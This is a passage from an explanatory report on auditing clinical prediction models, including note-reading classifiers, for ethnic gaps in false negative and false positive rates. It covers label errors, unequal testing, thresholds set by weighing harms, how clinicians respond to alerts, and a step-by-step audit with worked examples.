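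Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the link. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-III notes to predict death in hospital, then deleted 33 stigmatizing keywords from the test notes that contained them. The false negative rate fell from 42.7% to 41.7%, while deleting the same number of random words barely changed it. With notes from the first 24 hours, the original model's F1 score was 2.97 points lower for Black patients than for White patients. Retraining the model on notes without the keywords reduced this difference to 0.05 points. They concluded that removing stigmatizing language makes the model fairer.

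The error rates point to a different explanation. Liu and colleagues don't report them by race, but their other figures imply them. Their "recall" is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and their "precision" is the average of the PPV and the NPV (the share of unflagged notes whose patients survived). With a base rate of p,

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

average recall = (sensitivity + specificity)/2

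average precision = (PPV + NPV)/2.

The PPV and NPV themselves depend only on p, sensitivity and specificity, so there are three equations for three unknowns. Solving them for the 24-hour notes gives:

| Group | FNR with keywords | FNR without | FPR with keywords | FPR without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 74.5% | 74.5% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| White | 71.4% | 75.6% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The gap in missed deaths closed because the retrained model missed more deaths among White patients and just as many among Black patients as before. With notes from whole stays, retraining raised the false negative rate by about 12 points in both groups. The threshold stayed at 50%, so the retrained model may simply have given lower scores to everyone. These rates are per note rather than per patient and have no confidence intervals.

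Another of their experiments also gives little support to the link. The FNR was 5.3 points higher when an added sentence called the patient African American than when it called the patient Caucasian. If stigmatizing language raised the FNR more for Black patients, adding a history of "drug abuse" to both sentences should have widened this difference, but the difference was then 4.8 points. Racial differences in wording are well established, but nobody has yet shown that they cause an ethnic gap in FNR or FPR.

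### When the label is wrong

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group have a disease. In group A, staff record all 100 cases, and the model flags 80 of them. In group B, staff record only 70 cases. The model flags 56 of those 70 and 6 of the 30 unrecorded cases. In each group, it also flags 45 of the 900 patients without the disease.

| | Group A | Group B, measured | Group B, true |
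|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 14 | 38 |
| FNR | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| False alarms | 45 | 51 | 45 |
| FPR | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| PPV | 64% | 52% | 58% |

An audit would show equal FNRs, although the model misses nearly twice as many cases in group B. It would also count the six correct flags among the unrecorded cases as false positives, so the model would seem to flag group B slightly too often. If a hospital responded by raising the threshold for group B, the model would miss even more of that group's cases.

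If staff record a share r of the true cases, the true FNR is

1 − [r × S₁ + (1 − r) × S₀],

where S₁ is the model's sensitivity for recorded cases and S₀ its sensitivity for unrecorded ones. An auditor can measure S₁ but not S₀. With r at 70% and S₁ at 80%, the true FNR could be anywhere from 14%, if the model catches every unrecorded case, to 44%, if it catches none. A low S₀ is plausible in models that read notes, because a clinician who overlooked the disease probably wrote little that would point to it.

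Bootstrapping or using a larger test set cannot reveal this error, because every resample contains the same wrong labels. Training on these labels worsens the problem, because the model learns to classify patients like the 30 unrecorded cases as healthy.

### Codes, disclosure and treatment

Billing codes are a common source of such errors. Zhang and colleagues used these codes for most of their 57 tasks, and Tabaie and colleagues identified severe complications of childbirth partly from diagnosis and procedure codes. If staff treat a complication but don't code it, a true case appears as a non-case.

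Questionnaires, such as the drug use screening behind the opioid classifier's labels, depend on what patients disclose. Records of intimate partner violence do too. If patients in one group are less willing to tell staff about it, fewer of their cases will be recorded, and those may be the more obvious ones, which would make the model look better than it is.

As in the intensive care audits, unequal treatment can also create an FPR gap even when the record is accurate. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die without treatment, and the model flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Doctors save 40 of the 100 in group A but only 20 in group B, regardless of the model's score. The FPR is then 8.2% (77/940) in group A and 6.6% (61/920) in group B, although the model predicts untreated risk equally well in both.

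### Unequal testing

Many labels depend on a test that a clinician chose to order. Definitions of sepsis often require a blood culture, for example, so researchers count a patient who never had one as free of sepsis. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use "disparate censorship" for a difference in testing rates between groups when untested patients count as negative. The recorded label is

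ỹ = y × t,

where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and t is 1 if staff tested for it. They reserve "undertesting" for lower testing at the same level of risk, since a group with less disease may reasonably need fewer tests.

They analysed when undertesting makes a model rank patients less well in one group than in another:

- If both groups have the same mix of clinical findings, and the same findings mean the same risk, undertesting creates no gap. The model can't tell the groups apart, so the wrong labels affect its predictions for both equally.
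- If one group has more high-risk patients, undertesting that group creates a gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group matters much less because fewer cases go missing. In their simulations it produced an AUC gap of at most 0.01.
- If the same findings mean different risks in the two groups, a gap can arise unless the rule for testing ranks the patients within each group in the same order as their true risk.

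These results concern ranking, not FNR or FPR at a threshold. They also assume that the findings perfectly predict the disease, which is never true of clinical notes.

Differences in testing between Black and White patients are modest once the patients are comparable. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) matched emergency visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. At a Boston hospital, the share of visits with a blood count was 9.1 percentage points higher for White patients before matching and 1.7 points higher after. Staff took blood cultures in 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits. They tested Black patients more often for troponin, a marker of heart damage (19.3% of visits, compared with 17.2% for White patients). The patterns were similar at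 a Michigan hospital.

The blood culture figures imply that Black patients get about 8% fewer tests than White patients. Suppose that, as a result, staff fail to record 8% of infections in Black patients but record every infection in White patients. With the sensitivities from the worked example (80% for recorded cases and 20% for unrecorded ones), if the measured FNR were 20% in both groups, the true FNR among Black patients would be about 25%. The real effect is probably smaller, because clinicians tend to skip the test when infection seems unlikely. The troponin result suggests labels for heart attacks may be more complete for Black patients, so unequal testing doesn't always hide errors in the same group.

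Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the effect on a model without the true diagnoses. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) examines lactate tests in intensive care patients with sepsis for the same reason.

### Correcting the labels

A better outcome measure is the most direct remedy. The scoping review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* gives the example of Obermeyer and colleagues, who reduced bias in a programme for managing patients' health by changing the outcome label. The original algorithm predicted the cost of care, which understated the needs of Black patients because less money was spent on their care. For notes, the usual way to improve the label is to have an expert read the chart, but an expert can't find a symptom that nobody wrote down. Testing a random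 sample of the untested patients would be more reliable, though it is expensive and impossible for past admissions.

Other methods use the existing data and need stronger assumptions.

| Method | What it does | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Use tested patients only | Drops everyone without a result | Tested and untested patients with the same recorded findings have the same risk |
| Reweighting | Counts a tested patient five times if staff test one in five similar patients | The same, and staff test some patients of every kind |
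| Estimated labels | Gives untested patients a probability of disease instead of a zero | The same, and a correct model of how testing works |

The first assumption is doubtful in practice. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks ill in a way that nobody records, and then the tested patients are sicker than their notes suggest.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a method that estimates the missing labels. It first trains one model to predict disease among tested patients and another to predict who gets tested. It then repeats two steps until the results settle:

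1. Keep the test result for each tested patient, and give each untested patient the disease model's current probability.
2. Retrain the disease model on these labels, with a penalty that lowers an untested patient's predicted risk more when staff usually test similar patients.

If staff never test a certain kind of patient, the penalty vanishes and the data can't be used to correct the estimate. The method also assumes that ethnicity affects who gets tested but has no effect on the disease beyond the recorded findings. This assumption would fail if one group had a higher risk of the disease for reasons missing from the record.

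In one set of simulations, the method had a median AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 when untested patients counted as negative and 0.82 when the model learned from tested patients only. It had the smallest median difference between the groups' ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against FPR at every threshold. Chang and Wiens also tried it on 5,301 Black and White patients in MIMIC-III, predicting sepsis from 13 structured variables after hiding some labels to imitate unequal testing. The AUC was 0.62, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on all the labels, but three of the eight alternatives had smaller differences between the groups. This experiment did not use notes, and an AUC of 0.62 is low for clinical use.

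*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) addresses a narrower problem. Its method, PURPLE, estimates how common an underreported condition is in one group relative to another, without estimating how common it is in either. An auditor could compare that ratio with the ratio in the records. If the method suggested equal rates but one group had 30% fewer recorded cases, missing labels would be a likely explanation. The auditor would then have reason to doubt the measured FNR but could not correct it, because S₀ would still be unknown.

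### Missing and misrecorded ethnicity

The ethnicity field also has errors. At the Chicago centre that Sun and colleagues studied, a registration clerk typically asks for race and ethnicity before the visit. The researchers excluded 1,564 of 21,001 patients because the entry was missing. Sometimes the field exists but researchers can't use it. For *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, the data holders did not allow notes to be linked to patient identifiers, which ruled out any comparison by ethnicity.

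Wrong entries usually shrink a gap, as wrong guesses from patients' names do. Let a be the share of cases recorded as group A who really belong to group B, and b the reverse. If the model's errors are unrelated to the mistakes in the field, then

measured FNR gap = (1 − a − b) × true FNR gap.

Errors in recorded ethnicity distort measured gaps most for small groups. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 White and 40 Asian patients with a disease, and clerks record 2% of the White patients as Asian. Those 20 make up a third of the 60 patients recorded as Asian, so a true gap of 15 points would appear as 10. If a survey of patients measured a and b, the shares of each recorded group that belong to the other, the auditor could divide the apparent gap by (1 − a − b) to recover the true one, but this would also increase the margin of error by half.

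Misrecorded race can also create an apparent gap for a catch-all category such as "Other". The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes four models that predicted readmission after colorectal cancer surgery in 112,077 patients. The models failed a fairness test only for "Other" patients, who made up less than 6% of the total and may have included people whose race staff had misclassified.

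Researchers have begun to use clinical notes to fill in missing race entries in patient records. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, from the Toronto hospital network UHN, describes a 2026 study in which Abulibdeh and colleagues compared several language models at this task. The errors in this study are wrong guesses about race, not missed diagnoses. A neural network that followed the structure of the record, from sentences to notes to visits, was more accurate and had smaller differences between groups than models that read the text as one continuous sequence. Penalizing unequal error rates during training helped some models but made others less accurate.

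According to *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an essay on the study, the differences varied with how explicitly and fully clinicians had documented patients, and group size did not fully explain them. This is a problem for audits of models that read notes, because the formula above requires errors in recorded ethnicity to be unrelated to the model's errors.

Suppose a diagnostic model misses 30 of 100 cases among Black patients and 20 of 100 among White patients. Race is missing for 20 of the Black patients, who also have the shortest notes, and the model misses 12 of them. If an audit drops these patients, 18 missed cases remain among the other 80, so the false negative rate for Black patients falls to 22.5% and the measured gap is 2.5 percentage points instead of 10. Inferring race from the notes would help only if it worked for those 20 patients, whose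 notes contain the least information. Asking patients their race avoids this problem.

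## What missed cases and false alarms mean for patients

The harm an error does depends on what staff do when the model flags a patient. A patient wrongly flagged for opioid misuse can decline an offer of treatment, but stays in pain if a doctor responds to the flag by refusing a painkiller. The table compares three uses.

| Use | What a missed patient may lose | What a wrongly flagged patient may undergo |
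|---|---|---|
| Offer of addiction care | Medication, counselling, referral | Stigma, a misleading record, refusal of painkillers |
| Suicide-risk alert | A safety assessment or follow-up call | An unwanted psychiatric assessment |
| Mortality score | Closer monitoring, earlier intensive care | Needless invasive treatment, or pressure to limit treatment |

### An offer of addiction care

*Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of SMART-AI that the University of Wisconsin's hospital began using in March 2023 to find inpatients at risk of opioid use disorder. When a clinician opened a flagged patient's chart, an alert recommended consulting the addiction team and checking for withdrawal symptoms. The team could offer counselling, medication, harm reduction services or referral to treatment outside the hospital.

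A patient whom the tool misses may go home without seeing an addiction specialist. *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders* (Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang, 2026) reports that nearly 70,000 people in the US died of overdoses in the 12 months to December 2025. The Wisconsin researchers cite work that links leaving hospital before seeing an addiction specialist to a tenfold increase in overdose rates. But patients who leave early may differ in other ways, so a consultation might not have prevented all the extra overdoses.

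The trial suggests a smaller loss. Addiction consultations took place in 1.35% of hospital stays before the tool was introduced and 1.51% after, a difference that could be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.28). The share of patients who received medication for opioid use disorder was 0.76% before and 0.71% after. A patient the tool misses is worse off only if the doctor also fails to refer them, and the tool seems to have added few referrals.

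In a trial of an AI screening tool for opioid use disorder, readmissions within 30 days among patients who had a consultation fell from 13.7% in the earlier period to 7.9% in the later one. These figures cover everyone who had a consultation, and only 34 of the 267 consultations in the later period came directly through the tool's alert. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* nevertheless presents the drop as a benefit for patients whom the tool identified. The alerts may have reminded doctors to order some of the other consultations, but patients or care could also have changed between the two periods.

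The main concern for wrongly flagged patients is stigma. In their validation of the earlier opioid classifier, Afshar and colleagues warn that mislabelling can be "highly stigmatizing", but did not measure this harm. They also note that there is little evidence on the benefits and harms of screening in general.

False alarms are far more common when a tool predicts a future disorder than when it detects current misuse. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* (2026) reports that only 3.26% of patients in the highest-risk tenth went on to develop opioid use disorder. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports on a score sold by Epic, a health records company, in 704,764 primary care patients. Most of the patients it flagged had neither an overdose nor a diagnosis of the disorder, and it missed most of those who had either.

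If doctors cut back painkillers for everyone in that highest-risk tenth, about 97 of every 100 affected patients would be people who were not going to develop the disorder. An ethnic gap in false positives could then add to existing differences in pain treatment.

### A suicide-risk alert

If the model misses a patient at risk of suicide, that patient may go home without anyone asking about suicidal thoughts. A patient flagged by mistake may only have to answer a few questions, or may need to go through a full psychiatric assessment.

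The number of false alarms is large because suicide attempts are rare. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that used structured records from 77,973 patients at a Tennessee medical centre. In the highest-risk group, staff would have had to assess 271 patients for each one who attempted suicide within 30 days. The figure was 373 for White patients and 176 for Black patients, so White patients would have had about twice as many unnecessary assessments per attempt. This difference is uncertain because only 18 Black patients attempted suicide in the whole study.

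The STORM score for veterans shows a difference in the opposite direction. *Differences in adverse outcomes across race and ethnicity among veterans* reports that Black patients were less likely than White patients with similar scores to have a recorded adverse event within six months. Black, Hispanic and Asian patients were also less likely to die in that time, partly because of age differences between the groups. Flagged Black patients can therefore be at higher risk than flagged White patients in one system and at lower risk in another, so a hospital has to check the system it uses.

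Walsh and colleagues consider 271 assessments per attempt feasible. They assume that face-to-face screening takes about a minute, so each attempt would mean four and a half hours of questions. The same number would be much harder to justify if every flag led to a long assessment against the patient's wishes. They did not show the scores to clinicians, so their study has no evidence on what flagged patients would have gone through.

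A hospital could also stop screening patients with low scores. Walsh and colleagues estimate that automated screening of the lowest-risk group alone would free 50 hours of clinicians' time a month. In the parts of the hospital that screened everyone, two suicide attempts followed the 6,795 lowest-risk predictions. If staff stopped screening this group, they would no longer ask the screening questions of patients whom the model had missed.

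### A mortality score

Doctors may respond to a high predicted risk of death by, for example, moving the patient to intensive care. They may also start a goals-of-care conversation to discuss with the patient or family what treatment should achieve and whether to limit it. According to Roy and colleagues, if the score is too low, staff may recognize a patient's decline too late to change the outcome. If it is too high, a patient who would have survived may undergo invasive treatment, or the family may face a premature conversation about the end of life. These harms are plausible, but Roy and colleagues inferred them from how hospitals use the scores and did not measure them in patients.

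Doctors already assign "do not resuscitate" orders at significantly different rates to African American and White patients, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues. A model with a higher false positive rate for one group could widen such differences.

Limiting treatment can also hide the model's errors. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to die, of whom 40 would survive with full treatment. Doctors and families limit treatment, and 10 of those 40 die as a result. An audit would count only 30 false positives, and the 10 patients harmed most would count as correct predictions. If this happened more often in one ethnic group, that group's measured FPR would be too low.

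### The threshold implied by the two harms

A hospital can turn its judgement about the two errors into a threshold. Let C_FN be the harm of missing a patient who has the outcome and C_FP the harm of flagging one who does not. For a patient with risk r, the expected harm is (1 − r) × C_FP if the hospital flags the patient and r × C_FN if it does not. The two are equal at the threshold t:

(1 − t) × C_FP = t × C_FN, and therefore t = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

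If a missed case is nine times worse than a false alarm, the risk threshold for flagging a patient is t = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Flagging ten patients who each have a 10% risk finds one case and raises nine false alarms on average, so the harm from the false alarms equals the harm of the missed case it prevents.

The formula can also show how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm at a given threshold, since C_FN/C_FP = (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad. The 5% threshold in the colorectal cancer study implies that a missed recurrence is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary test. The Wisconsin tool also sent alerts at a predicted probability of 5%, which implies the same ratio if its scores were calibrated.

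Calibration matters because the formula uses the patient's true risk. In the suicide study, patients in the top group had predicted risks above 3.2%, a threshold suited to a hospital that considers a miss about 30 times worse than a false alarm. But only 0.3% to 0.4% of these predictions preceded an attempt, so the hospital would have accepted roughly 250 to 330 false alarms for each correct one. If scores are miscalibrated in only one ethnic group, a single threshold gives that group a different trade-off that nobody chose.

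The formula gives one risk threshold for all groups only if a missed case and a false alarm each do the same harm to every patient, and they may not. In *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, for example, the missed Black patients were more severely ill than the missed White patients. If missing a very ill patient is 19 times as bad as a false alarm rather than nine times, the threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.05. This supports a lower threshold for very ill patients of any ethnicity, not one based on ethnicity alone.

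Net benefit uses the same trade-off to compare models or thresholds. It subtracts the weighted false positives (FP) from the true positives (TP) and divides by the number of patients, n:

net benefit = [TP − FP × t/(1 − t)]/n.

With t = 0.10, nine false alarms cancel out one case found. At a threshold of 0.40, the opioid classifier at Rush found 521 cases and raised 234 false alarms, so its net benefit is (521 − 234/9)/54,095, or 92 per 10,000 stays. At 0.55, the net benefit is 72 per 10,000. Using the lower threshold instead of the higher one is therefore as good as finding 20 more cases per 10,000 stays with no extra false alarms. The lower threshold would remain better unless a false alarm were worse than a missed case.

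Net benefit is harder to compare between ethnic groups because it can't exceed a group's base rate. At Rush, the maximum is 191 per 10,000 stays for Black patients and 84 for White patients, so a higher net benefit for Black patients would not show that the classifier works better for them.

### From rates to numbers of patients

A twofold gap in FNR can become a fourfold gap in the number of patients missed. The table applies the FNRs from the opioid audit to the numbers of hospital stays that Afshar and colleagues report for Rush.

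| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 17,568 | 23,417 |
| Stays with opioid misuse | 336 (1.9%) | 196 (0.8%) |
| FNR | 32% | 17% |
| Missed cases | 108 | 33 |
| Missed cases per 10,000 stays | 61 | 14 |

Black patients have a false negative rate 1.9 times as high and a base rate 2.3 times as high, so the model misses 4.3 times as many cases per 10,000 stays among them.

The calculation assumes that both FNRs apply at Rush. They cannot both apply at the threshold where the recalibrated classifier had a sensitivity of 81%, because it missed only about 119 cases across all groups there, and the table has 141 in just two groups. If the FNR were 19% in both groups, the difference would be smaller, but the classifier would still miss 36 Black and 16 White patients per 10,000 stays.

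The FNR matters more to an individual patient who misuses opioids. The number of cases missed per 10,000 stays helps a hospital decide where to add staff, because it shows how much need for care the classifier leaves unmet in each group.

Small differences in FPR can also affect many people. In the SMART-AI study, Afshar and colleagues report FPRs of 3% for both Black and White patients, but 29% of flagged Black patients and 22% of flagged White patients were false alarms. Rounding could hide a difference in FPR that explains part of this gap. For example, FPRs of 3.4% and 2.5% would both round to 3%, but would produce 340 and 250 false alarms per 10,000 patients without substance misuse.

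### Which error should come first?

Zhang and colleagues give priority to the gap in missed cases, partly because a model that never flags anyone has no specificity gap. But a model that flags everyone likewise has no gap in missed cases. Their other reason, that missed cases are worse than false alarms in a diagnostic tool, is stronger but depends on what follows the diagnosis.

The argument for putting missed cases first is convincing when treatment is urgent and a false alarm leads only to a quick check. Roy and colleagues prioritize missed cases for sepsis, citing research in which each hour's delay in effective antibiotics for septic shock was associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. They would compare groups at a fixed alarm rate, because clinicians who receive too many false alarms may ignore real ones. They also prioritize missed cases for hospital readmission, where a false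 positive mainly wastes follow-up care.

False positives can do more harm than false negatives when the response withholds care, is hard to reverse or goes against the patient's wishes. Suppose a hospital uses a mortality score to decide when to suggest limiting treatment, and considers a mistaken suggestion four times as bad as a delayed one. The threshold is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. The hospital would accept many false negatives at this threshold, and an ethnic gap in false positives would be more serious than one in false negatives.

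For mortality scores, Roy and colleagues prioritize calibration over either error rate, because doctors and families use the probability itself. If a family hears that the risk of death is 60% when it is really 40%, the error may influence their decision even if the score crosses no threshold.

A hospital that prioritizes a small FNR gap can also end up choosing a model that misses more cases in one group and no fewer in another, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment on stigmatizing language. Zhang and colleagues question whether it is ethical to improve results for one group at another's expense, and leave health care providers to decide case by case. Reporting each group's FNR as well as the gap would at least show when the gap has narrowed only because the model misses more cases in one group.

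### Do clinicians act on flags equally?

A flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The share of true cases that receive care because of the model is

share reached = sensitivity × share of flagged cases in which staff act.

In Wisconsin, the tool flagged 157 stays, and its alerts led directly to a consultation in 34 of them (22%). Clinicians dismissed 3,789 of the 4,328 alerts without giving a reason, although many were repeats, with a median of ten alerts per flagged stay. If staff acted on 22% of flags in both groups, the opioid classifier's sensitivities of 68% for Black patients and 83% for White patients would lead to consultations for 15% and 18% of cases, so a 15-point gap in flags would become a 3-point gap in care. If a model instead had 80% sensitivity in both groups, but staff acted on 50% of flags in one group and 35% in the other, the gap in care would be 12 points.

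The largest study of whether clinicians respond differently to alerts depending on the patient's race found little difference. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, examined 2.85 million primary care alerts in New York, such as vaccination and screening reminders. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of them. After adjustment for the particular alert and the clinician, the odds of a response did not differ significantly between White patients and any other racial or ethnic group. Without this adjustment, the odds were about 2% lower for Black patients than for White patients, and higher for Asian and Hispanic patients.

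The adjusted result suggests that the same clinician responds similarly to the same alert whatever the patient's race. But if some groups more often see clinicians who ignore alerts, those patients still receive less care, and adjusting for the clinician removes that difference from the result. Relative to preventive care alerts, Black patients were also less than half as likely as White patients to have medication alerts, and about 30% more likely to have chronic disease alerts. These differences may partly reflect different medical needs.

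A smaller New Zealand study is compatible with a larger difference. *Medication risk management and health equity in New Zealand general practice* (Leitch, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,611 alerts about risky prescriptions. Clinicians took action in 49% of cases involving European patients. The adjusted odds ratio for Māori patients was 0.88 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.22), which is compatible with an action rate of about 38% to 54%. The study also counted 253 alerts that clinicians never received because the system limited repeat notifications, so those alerts can't be used to measure how clinicians respond.

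The design of an alert can affect whether staff respond to it equally for all ethnic groups. In *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing*, Black patients had about twice the odds of being tested as White patients before the alerts began. Alerts that recommended tests for selected patients did not change this. When the alerts instead carried an instruction to offer everyone a test, testing rates were similar in all groups whenever an alert appeared. A clear instruction may allow fewer differences in judgement than a risk score, although this study involved a routine test rather than a sensitive diagnosis.

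### From errors to health outcomes

Few studies measure how an error-rate gap affects patients' health. The opioid audit compared the predicted risks of missed patients, and clinicians in the suicide study did not see its scores. The two large alert studies recorded whether clinicians acted but not whether patients benefited.

The Wisconsin trial comes closest because it measured readmissions after a note-reading tool went into use. *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (2025), which reports the trial, includes race in its statistical models. Compared with patients of mixed, unknown or other race, the adjusted odds of an opioid-related consultation were 2.00 times as high for White patients, 1.62 times as high for Black patients and 0.79 times as high for Hispanic patients. These figures combine all hospital stays from before and after the tool was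 introduced, so they don't show whether it helped one group more than another. They may reflect differences in opioid use as well as in access to care.

Answering that question would take a much larger trial. With a readmission rate of about 10%, reliably detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in the tool's effect between two groups would require roughly 1,100 patients with consultations per group in each period. The Wisconsin hospital had 267 such patients in total during its eight-month test of the tool.

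## How a subgroup audit is carried out

A hospital should choose the groups, the threshold and the tolerable gap for a subgroup audit before anyone sees the results, because an auditor who chooses them afterwards can often make a gap appear or disappear.

### The steps

Suppose a hospital has bought a classifier that reads the notes from a patient's first 24 hours and estimates the risk of opioid misuse. The hospital has records from a year of past stays in which nurses gave patients a drug use questionnaire. All the figures in this example are made up.

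1. Name the decision and the threshold. An addiction nurse will visit every flagged patient. The hospital considers a missed case nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which gives a threshold of 10%.
2. Fix the groups and the largest tolerable gap. The hospital will compare Black and Hispanic patients with White patients. It will tolerate a gap of 10 percentage points in FNR but only 1 point in FPR, because almost all patients are free of opioid misuse and 1 point means about 150 extra visits per 15,000 stays. It names the FNR gap between Black and White patients as the main comparison.
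3. Count the patients with the outcome in each group. The test data contain 300 cases among Black patients, 400 among White patients and 40 among Hispanic patients. If the model misses about 20% of cases, the minimum detectable FNR gap is 9 points for Black patients and 19 points for Hispanic patients. The hospital therefore knows in advance that it can't settle the question for Hispanic patients without more years of data or a partner hospital.
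4. Keep each patient in one part of the data. The hospital uses one part to adjust scores or thresholds and the other to test, and all of a patient's stays go into the same part. It also removes notes written after the first 24 hours, since a later note may record the questionnaire result.
5. Calculate both error rates, with intervals.

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with opioid misuse | 300 | 400 | 40 |
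| Missed cases (FNR) | 84 (28%) | 68 (17%) | 10 (25%) |
| Stays without opioid misuse | 14,700 | 39,600 | 3,960 |
| False alarms (FPR) | 294 (2.0%) | 713 (1.8%) | 75 (1.9%) |
| FNR gap from White patients (95% interval) | 11 points (5 to 17) | | 8 points (−4 to 24) |

The model misses a larger share of cases among Black patients than among White patients. The interval for this gap includes the hospital's limit of 10 points, so the true gap could be above or below it. The result for Hispanic patients is inconclusive. The false positive rate gap between Black and White patients is 0.2 points (−0.1 to 0.5), well within the limit. These intervals treat stays as independent, so a hospital with many repeat patients should resample patients rather than stays.

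6. Check calibration and labels. Among stays with a predicted risk of 6% to 10%, nurses found opioid misuse in 33 of 300 for Black patients (11%) and 32 of 400 for White patients (8%). The scores just below the threshold may be too low for Black patients, although 33 cases are too few to be sure. To check the labels, the hospital counts the patients in each group whom nobody screened and asks an expert to read a random sample of their charts.
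7. Read a sample of misclassified notes. Two clinicians read 40 missed cases from each of the two larger groups without seeing the patients' ethnicity. Drug use is absent from 22 of the Black patients' notes and 12 of the White patients' notes. If the samples are typical, such notes account for 15 points of the FNR for Black patients and 5 points for White patients, or most of the 11-point gap. The main cause would then be what staff wrote, which a better reading of the same notes could not fix.
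8. Report the counts behind every percentage, the threshold, the limits fixed in step 2, the minimum detectable gaps and the number of patients with no recorded ethnicity. Include the comparisons that showed no gap.
9. Repeat the audit after deployment. Three months of use would bring about 75 cases among Black patients and 100 among White patients, enough to detect only a gap of about 17 points reliably. The share of patients flagged in each group is a quicker warning sign because it uses every stay. Nurses should also keep giving everyone the questionnaire. If they assess only flagged patients, they will stop recording the cases that the model misses, and the FNR will seem to fall.

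Comparing AUCs within groups can't replace step 5. Hospitals usually apply one threshold to all patients, so *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues) proposes an AUC that also compares a group's patients with everyone else. In the earlier example of two groups whose scores differ by 0.3, the AUC is 0.86 within each group. But a group A patient with the outcome outscores a group B patient without it only 80% of the time, while a group B patient with the outcome outscores a group A patient without it 90% of the time.

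*Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) matches clinically similar patients from different groups and averages the absolute difference in their predicted risks. In a model of delirium after surgery, Asian patients had the largest disparity compared with similar White patients. Because the measure ignores the sign of each difference, it can't show whether the model overstated or understated Asian patients' risk.

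### The Stanford audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit at Stanford that is a good example for practice because the paper reports the counts, the hours it took and the problems. The team tested two models that predict death within about 12 months. Clinicians would use the predictions to choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about the care a patient would want near the end of life.

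Epic's End-of-Life Index is a logistic regression with 46 inputs, including demographics, laboratory results, diagnoses and medications. Stanford's own model has 13,189 inputs, including demographics and orders for tests and procedures. Lu and colleagues list no clinical notes among either model's inputs, so their results don't show how a model trained on notes would perform, but a hospital could use the same procedure to audit one.

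The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care, and counted "no" as a positive label. Waiting to see which patients died would have delayed the audit by a year or more.

| Setting and model | Labels | Positive labels | FNR | FPR | PPV | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 68 | 63% | 2% | 83% | 4.1 |
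| Cancer ward, Epic | 150 | 105 | 73% | 9% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer ward, Stanford | 114 | 79 | 11% | 43% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 133 | 80% | 5% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 99 | 31% | 13% | 80% | 1.5 |

The last column divides the number of positive labels by the number of deaths the model predicted, so a value above 1 suggests that the model understates risk. But many patients whose death would not surprise their clinician may survive the year, so even a perfectly calibrated model could score above 1. In primary care, the label also covered two years, while the prediction covered only one. The comparison between the two models is also flawed, because clinicians could see the Stanford model's flags when they answered.

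The main ethnic finding was that, among Hispanic or Latino patients on the cancer ward whose race was recorded as "Other", the Epic model flagged only 2 of the 22 whom clinicians had labelled positive, an FNR of 91%. The observed/expected ratio for this group was 6.9, more than twice the ratio for the whole ward. Clinicians had given positive labels to this group about as often as to others, so Lu and colleagues lean towards thinking the model underestimated these patients' risk, but they acknowledge that the clinicians might have overestimated it.

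The difference in missed cases is of borderline statistical significance. The model caught 2 of 22 positive cases in Hispanic patients and about 26 of the other 83. An exact test comparing these rates gives a p-value of about 0.055, before any correction for the many subgroups the team examined. Some patients also appear more than once because they returned to hospital. The finding justifies a larger test of the Epic model in Hispanic patients, but it doesn't establish the size of the gap.

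The team calculated sample sizes in advance, but only for calibration across all patients. The required sample for the cancer ward was 19 patients, far too few to compare ethnic groups.

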